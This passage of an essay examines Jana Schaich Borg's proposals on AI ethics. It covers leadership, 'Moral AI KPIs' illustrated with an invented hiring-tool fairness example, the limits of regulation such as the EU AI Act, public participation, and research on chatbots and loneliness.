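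Schaich Borg would train product managers and engineering managers first, because they typically determine how development goes day to day. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about the ethical use of generative AI. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards that leaders had set, not as gatekeepers who could stop a product on their own ethical judgment. They could review their team's work or protect private data without special backing, but they needed the organisation's support to run an audit or delay a launch.

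Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and company principles were clear. The survey can't show that the leaders caused the difference, since a company with a strong ethical culture may also choose leaders who share it. But it supports Schaich Borg's emphasis on senior leaders, and it suggests that training product managers will achieve little if their bosses don't back them.

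### Moral AI KPIs

Schaich Borg wants companies to add Moral AI KPIs. A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measure of how a product or an employee is doing, such as monthly sales. Moral AI KPIs would measure a product's ethical effects and count towards pay and promotion. Leaders would develop them with product and engineering managers, and the leaders' own pay would depend on them too. Employees keep reporting that financial goals take priority whatever their leaders say about ethics, and she considers these KPIs one of the most efficient ways to change that impression.

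She doesn't give an example in the essay, so this one is invented. Suppose a company's software reads job applications and draws up a shortlist, and everyone on the shortlist is qualified. The results for one quarter are below.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 250 | |
| Shortlisted | 240 | 120 | |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 24% | 24% | 1.00 |
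| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |

Men and women do equally well among all applicants, but a qualified woman has only four-fifths of a qualified man's chance. If the company's leaders decide that qualified people should have an equal chance, they could set a target of 0.95 for the ratio in the bottom row and tie part of the product manager's bonus and their own to meeting it.

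The manager could reach the target by improving the tool until it shortlists 143 qualified women instead of 120, or by shortlisting 202 qualified men instead of 240, which helps nobody. The company would therefore need another condition, for example that the share of qualified men who are shortlisted must not fall. Somebody also has to judge who is qualified, including among the people the tool rejected, and it shouldn't be the team whose bonus depends on the result.

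An even easier way to game the indicator is to choose it after seeing the results. This manager could report the 1.00 and leave out the 0.80. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to try to justify a model as fair. No common standard prevents this. "There's no GAAP for fairness," an executive says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, referring to the generally accepted principles of financial accounting. So leaders have to choose the measure in advance, which is the kind of ethical decision Schaich Borg says they leave to their staff.

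There is some evidence that KPIs affect behaviour. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which some employees' KPIs had come to include good documentation of how a model performs. This kept them doing laborious work that people used to do mainly on their own initiative. But documents are easier to count than fair decisions, and other studies in the review report concerns that documentation could become an exercise in compliance. An employee can meet a documentation KPI by writing a thorough report on an unfair tool. Schaich Borg's KPIs are meant to track moral impact itself, which is a better target but much harder to measure.

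### Leaders who make mistakes

Toward the end of the essay, Schaich Borg says leaders should not feel they have to be morally perfect, which she calls a "perhaps controversial piece of advice". Nobody knows how to solve every ethical problem that AI raises, and she expects the industry to make many moral mistakes. She thinks the public wants evidence that leaders are trying hard to prevent mistakes and will take responsibility for those they make. She asks leaders to adopt and publicly show a "moral growth mindset", the view that people and organisations can get better at ethics through practice and mistakes. That may mean admitting that they need to work out their own values first.

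This attitude makes Schaich Borg's other steps more likely to work. A leader who has to appear faultless has a reason to discourage bad news, and employees will stop reporting concerns if every report embarrasses the boss. But the people who learn from a mistake are often not the people who suffer from it. A woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected gains nothing from the company's moral growth, and the essay doesn't spell out what taking responsibility would mean for her. A company could also talk about growth for years while making the same mistake. A Moral AI KPI would help, because the company could hardly claim to be learning if its ratio stayed at 0.80 every quarter.

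### When ethics costs money

Schaich Borg tells leaders that ethical conduct will benefit their companies, since consumers and voters will eventually punish companies they don't trust. She acknowledges that the necessary changes will probably require substantial investment and that shareholders press companies to adopt AI.

Research inside companies suggests that they usually put revenue ahead of responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of their 161 studies that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. In personnel, finance and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or people with the right expertise. Horneber (2025) reviewed earlier research and likewise found that organisations adopt policies on responsible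 AI but don't carry them out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that companies still judge most AI practitioners on speed, accuracy and delivery.

Moral AI KPIs address this directly, but their effect depends on how much weight they carry. Schaich Borg says that companies should use them alongside existing KPIs, but doesn't say what should happen when the two conflict. If sales determine three-quarters of a bonus and the shortlist ratio determines one-quarter, a manager who can meet only one target by the deadline earns a bonus three times as large by choosing sales. The company could instead pay no bonus unless the ratio reaches a minimum. This would make it much harder for managers to sacrifice the ethical target for sales, but would also give them a stronger reason to manipulate the ratio.

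Her argument from trust is strongest for products whose faults the public can see. Anyone could look at Gemini's pictures and complain, and investors noticed within days. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, not the 60% and the 48%. The employer pays for the tool and may be quite happy with it. Distrust is therefore unlikely to hurt the company much, so its leaders would adopt the KPI only out of conviction or because the law required it.

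## What does she want from regulation and from the public?

Schaich Borg wants governments to regulate AI, although she expects them to do it late and incompletely. Her interviewer at herCAREER mentioned the European Union's AI Act and other rules then under way, and asked how anyone could usefully regulate AI when people can't agree on what is fair. She answered that it would be naive to expect regulation to resolve AI's ethical problems, and that it is "always going to be too slow" and "never going to be sufficient", but without it "there is no chance."

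### Why she thinks regulation is necessary

Schaich Borg thinks things will "go off the rails" if companies don't feel that anyone is going to regulate and monitor them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, made a similar case more bluntly at a federal roundtable. She said companies fire their ethical AI groups because it is "specifically not in their financial interests to be ethical," according to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Duke Faculty Join Federal Roundtable Focused on AI*. Rudin's claim is hard to reconcile with Schaich Borg's message to business leaders that ethical conduct will pay. That message is least convincing for products such as hiring tools, whose faults the public can't see.

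*Moral AI* adds an argument about competition, which all three authors share. As Ethics Unwrapped summarises it, scientists want the thrill and rewards of discovery, managers and shareholders want the profits, and the United States and China each believe they must not lose the race. A company that slows down to fix an ethical problem may lose business to one that doesn't. A law that binds both companies removes that disadvantage within one country, but does nothing about the race between countries.

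The book's chapter on responsibility gives another reason. In 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. In Szczęch's account, Schaich Borg and her co-authors consider the case for blaming nearly everyone involved: the safety driver, who had looked away for several seconds; the victim; the developers, who hadn't allowed for jaywalkers; Uber, for its low safety standards; and the state of Arizona, which let Uber test its cars after California had refused. They don't settle who was responsible, but they warn that leaving the question open weakens the incentive to make systems safer and makes it harder to compensate victims. Legislators can settle at least the legal part in advance by deciding who has to pay.

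Monitoring matters as much as the rules. GZERO's *How to govern the unknown* (2024) gives the maximum penalty under the AI Act as 7% of a company's annual global revenue. Suppose a company with revenue of €10 billion can save €100 million by skipping the safeguards that the law requires. The largest possible fine is €700 million. If the company cares only about money and sees a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €35 million, so skipping the safeguards is profitable. It stops being profitable only when the chance of a full fine rises above one in seven.

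### Why she thinks it will be late and insufficient

The AI Act is an obvious example of slow regulation, though Schaich Borg didn't give herCAREER any examples. GZERO describes its adoption as the end of a five-year effort. OpenAI released ChatGPT well into that period, and legislators had to add rules for systems like it.

"Always" is too strong, though. Employment discrimination laws are much older than hiring software, but they apply to it because they prohibit an outcome, whatever tool the employer used. Rules about a particular technology can't be written until it exists, so Schaich Borg's complaint fits them much better than it fits general rules.

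In her CogX essay, Schaich Borg describes a different kind of lag, writing that AI regulation "is behind what the majority of American citizens want". Polls mostly support her. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A legislator couldn't work out from either result what a law should say, because someone who worries about deepfakes and someone who worries about losing a job can both want more regulation and still vote against each other's bill.

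Her evidence that regulation is insufficient is stronger. Google's elite legal team did not protect it from the Gemini scandal, and a historically inaccurate picture may be legal. The book's chapter on privacy gives an example of a rule that people follow with little benefit to anyone. Companies publish terms that explain what they do with personal data, and users agree to them. According to Szczęch, the book says that the terms are so long and hard to understand that almost nobody reads them, and that a user who refuses may lose access to a service with no alternative. The company therefore gets the user's consent without giving the user much more control than before.

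### What the book proposes, and what she leaves open

The three authors' recommendations include public rules for making and using AI ethically, as well as a discussion with users. They point out that nobody has to follow voluntary principles, which is the best argument for turning some of them into law. But there is no accepted measure of a product's moral effects. This is as much a problem for a regulator as for a company that wants a Moral AI KPI, since an inspector can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to measure. The book ends with the optimistic claim that people can still shape AI through research, regulation and education.

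Schaich Borg doesn't tell herCAREER or the readers of her CogX essay which rules she wants, who should enforce them or what the penalties should be. These details would change what happens to the invented hiring tool that shortlists 60% of qualified men and 48% of qualified women. If the law only made the employer publish the two figures, applicants and journalists could put pressure on the employer. A legal minimum for the ratio between the figures would force a change, but legislators would first have to choose a definition of fairness. If rejected applicants could sue, courts would choose the definition case by case. She also doesn't say whether the rules should apply to the company that built the tool or the employer that uses it.

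The law has changed slowly since then. The AI Act applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. In the United States, Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law on AI.

### Getting involved

At the end of the interview, herCAREER asked Schaich Borg about the way forward. "Everybody needs to get involved," she said, but people should approach the task from the standpoint of their own moral growth, "and not as policewomen." The word "policewomen" probably reflects her audience, since herCAREER is a careers platform for women. When it announced her talk, it promised a discussion of the role women "must play" in shaping a future with AI.

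This extends to everyone the moral growth mindset that she recommends to business leaders. Someone who objects to a biased hiring tool should also ask how they judge job applicants themselves. That seems sensible, since people who expect to be shamed for their mistakes tend to hide them. But Schaich Borg also wants companies to feel that someone is watching them, which is a kind of policing. The growth mindset and the policing are compatible only if regulators do the policing and the public does something else, and she says little about what that is. The CogX essay mentions buying from trusted companies and voting, but neither helps much against a tool whose results people never see.

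The show notes for *Dr. Jana S. Borg*, her 2024 conversation with Jim Doty on Into the Magic Shop, list community involvement in regulating new technologies and the importance of diverse perspectives among the topics. The notes don't describe what form this involvement would take.

Canada's experience suggests that the form of public participation matters a great deal. Its government departments must assess the risks of their automated decision systems before relying on them. Stuff (2026) argues that Canada is no model for public participation, though many people consider these assessments the gold standard. The assessments depend on departments reporting on themselves, and the government has asked technical experts, not the public, what is acceptable and what should stop. A citizen who took Schaich Borg's advice could have commented in a 30-day online public consultation in October 2025,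 but would have had no say in what happened to the comment.

Her research offers another way to take part, through surveys like the ones on kidneys. Szczęch says the authors call a model "artificial improved democracy" if it is built from such surveys and corrected for what better-informed people would choose. He doubts that it would work, because survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and what people choose after a lesson depends on how it was taught. He also thinks that calling the corrected judgments "better" assumes there is a single true ethics.

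The last objection seems to me­an less than it appears to.

Someone might give a kidney to a younger patient because she believes a transplant lasts for life. If she learns that it often doesn't, she may choose differently, and she would call the new choice better by her own standards. His point about teaching is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide which facts people need to know. Taking part in a survey also doesn't give anyone power over how a hospital uses the results.

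### AI as a lens

Schaich Borg doesn't think people can settle these questions by working on AI alone. She told herCAREER that people would first have to decide what gender fairness in hiring looks like, then added that "in the end, AI is just a lens" and that society has to ask the same questions.

An employer with ten human recruiters can avoid deciding how to treat gender in hiring. One recruiter may favour women to make up for past discrimination, another may ignore gender, and a third may prefer men without realising it. Without a written rule, nobody has to defend one. When the employer replaces the recruiters with a program, somebody has to choose a target, which makes their existing disagreement visible.

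The lens also helps explain the conflict in the earlier example of 50 jobs. Equal chances for qualified applicants conflicted with equal shares for men and women because women had had less access to training. If training had been equally available and 50 men and 50 women had been qualified, both rules would have given 25 jobs to men and 25 to women. The employer's programmers can only choose between the two rules, but better access to training would make that choice unnecessary.

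Still, "just a lens" understates what AI changes, because AI can also create problems that don't come from society's disagreements about fairness. If a hundred firms buy the same hiring program, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants of one firm.

### Chatbots and human contact

Schaich Borg's worry about chatbots, including her fear of a "famine of social interaction", comes from the other half of her research. She told herCAREER that her lab is trying to understand what human connection is and what people need from each other, partly to find out how AI could interfere with it. She thinks researchers haven't studied this enough. In February 2026 she sat on a panel about AI companionship and intimacy at Duke University's *2026 Conference on Society-Centered AI*, which lists Sinnott-Armstrong as the moderator.

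She doesn't think chatbots are bad for everyone. She said some autistic people feel heard by an AI in ways they feel humans can't manage, and she cited evidence that people with post-traumatic stress disorder can be more comfortable disclosing things to a chatbot because they don't feel judged. That comfort doesn't necessarily lead to recovery. A patient who tells a chatbot about a trauma may then find it easier to tell a therapist, or may decide there is no need to.

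Chatbot use could make people lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to look for a friend in a machine. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different types of chatbot and conversation in a four-week experiment. The participants decided how long to use the chatbot, and those who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. Because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, this finding is a correlation. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

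De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found the opposite effect. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard helped to explain the benefit, which is what Schaich Borg said about some autistic users. The study is better evidence of cause, but only over periods of up to a week.

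The results don't contradict her, because the experiment measured how people felt, while she was talking about their contact with other people. Someone who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may have less reason to call a friend, and after a year could be less lonely but see fewer people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats harm to users' relationships with other people as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and also discusses possible benefits. A good test would have some regular users give up their chatbots for several months while others carried on, then compare how much time each group spent with other people. It would need enough autistic people and people with post-traumatic stress to show whether they differ from other users, because a rule limiting hours of use could protect most users but take away something these groups rely on.
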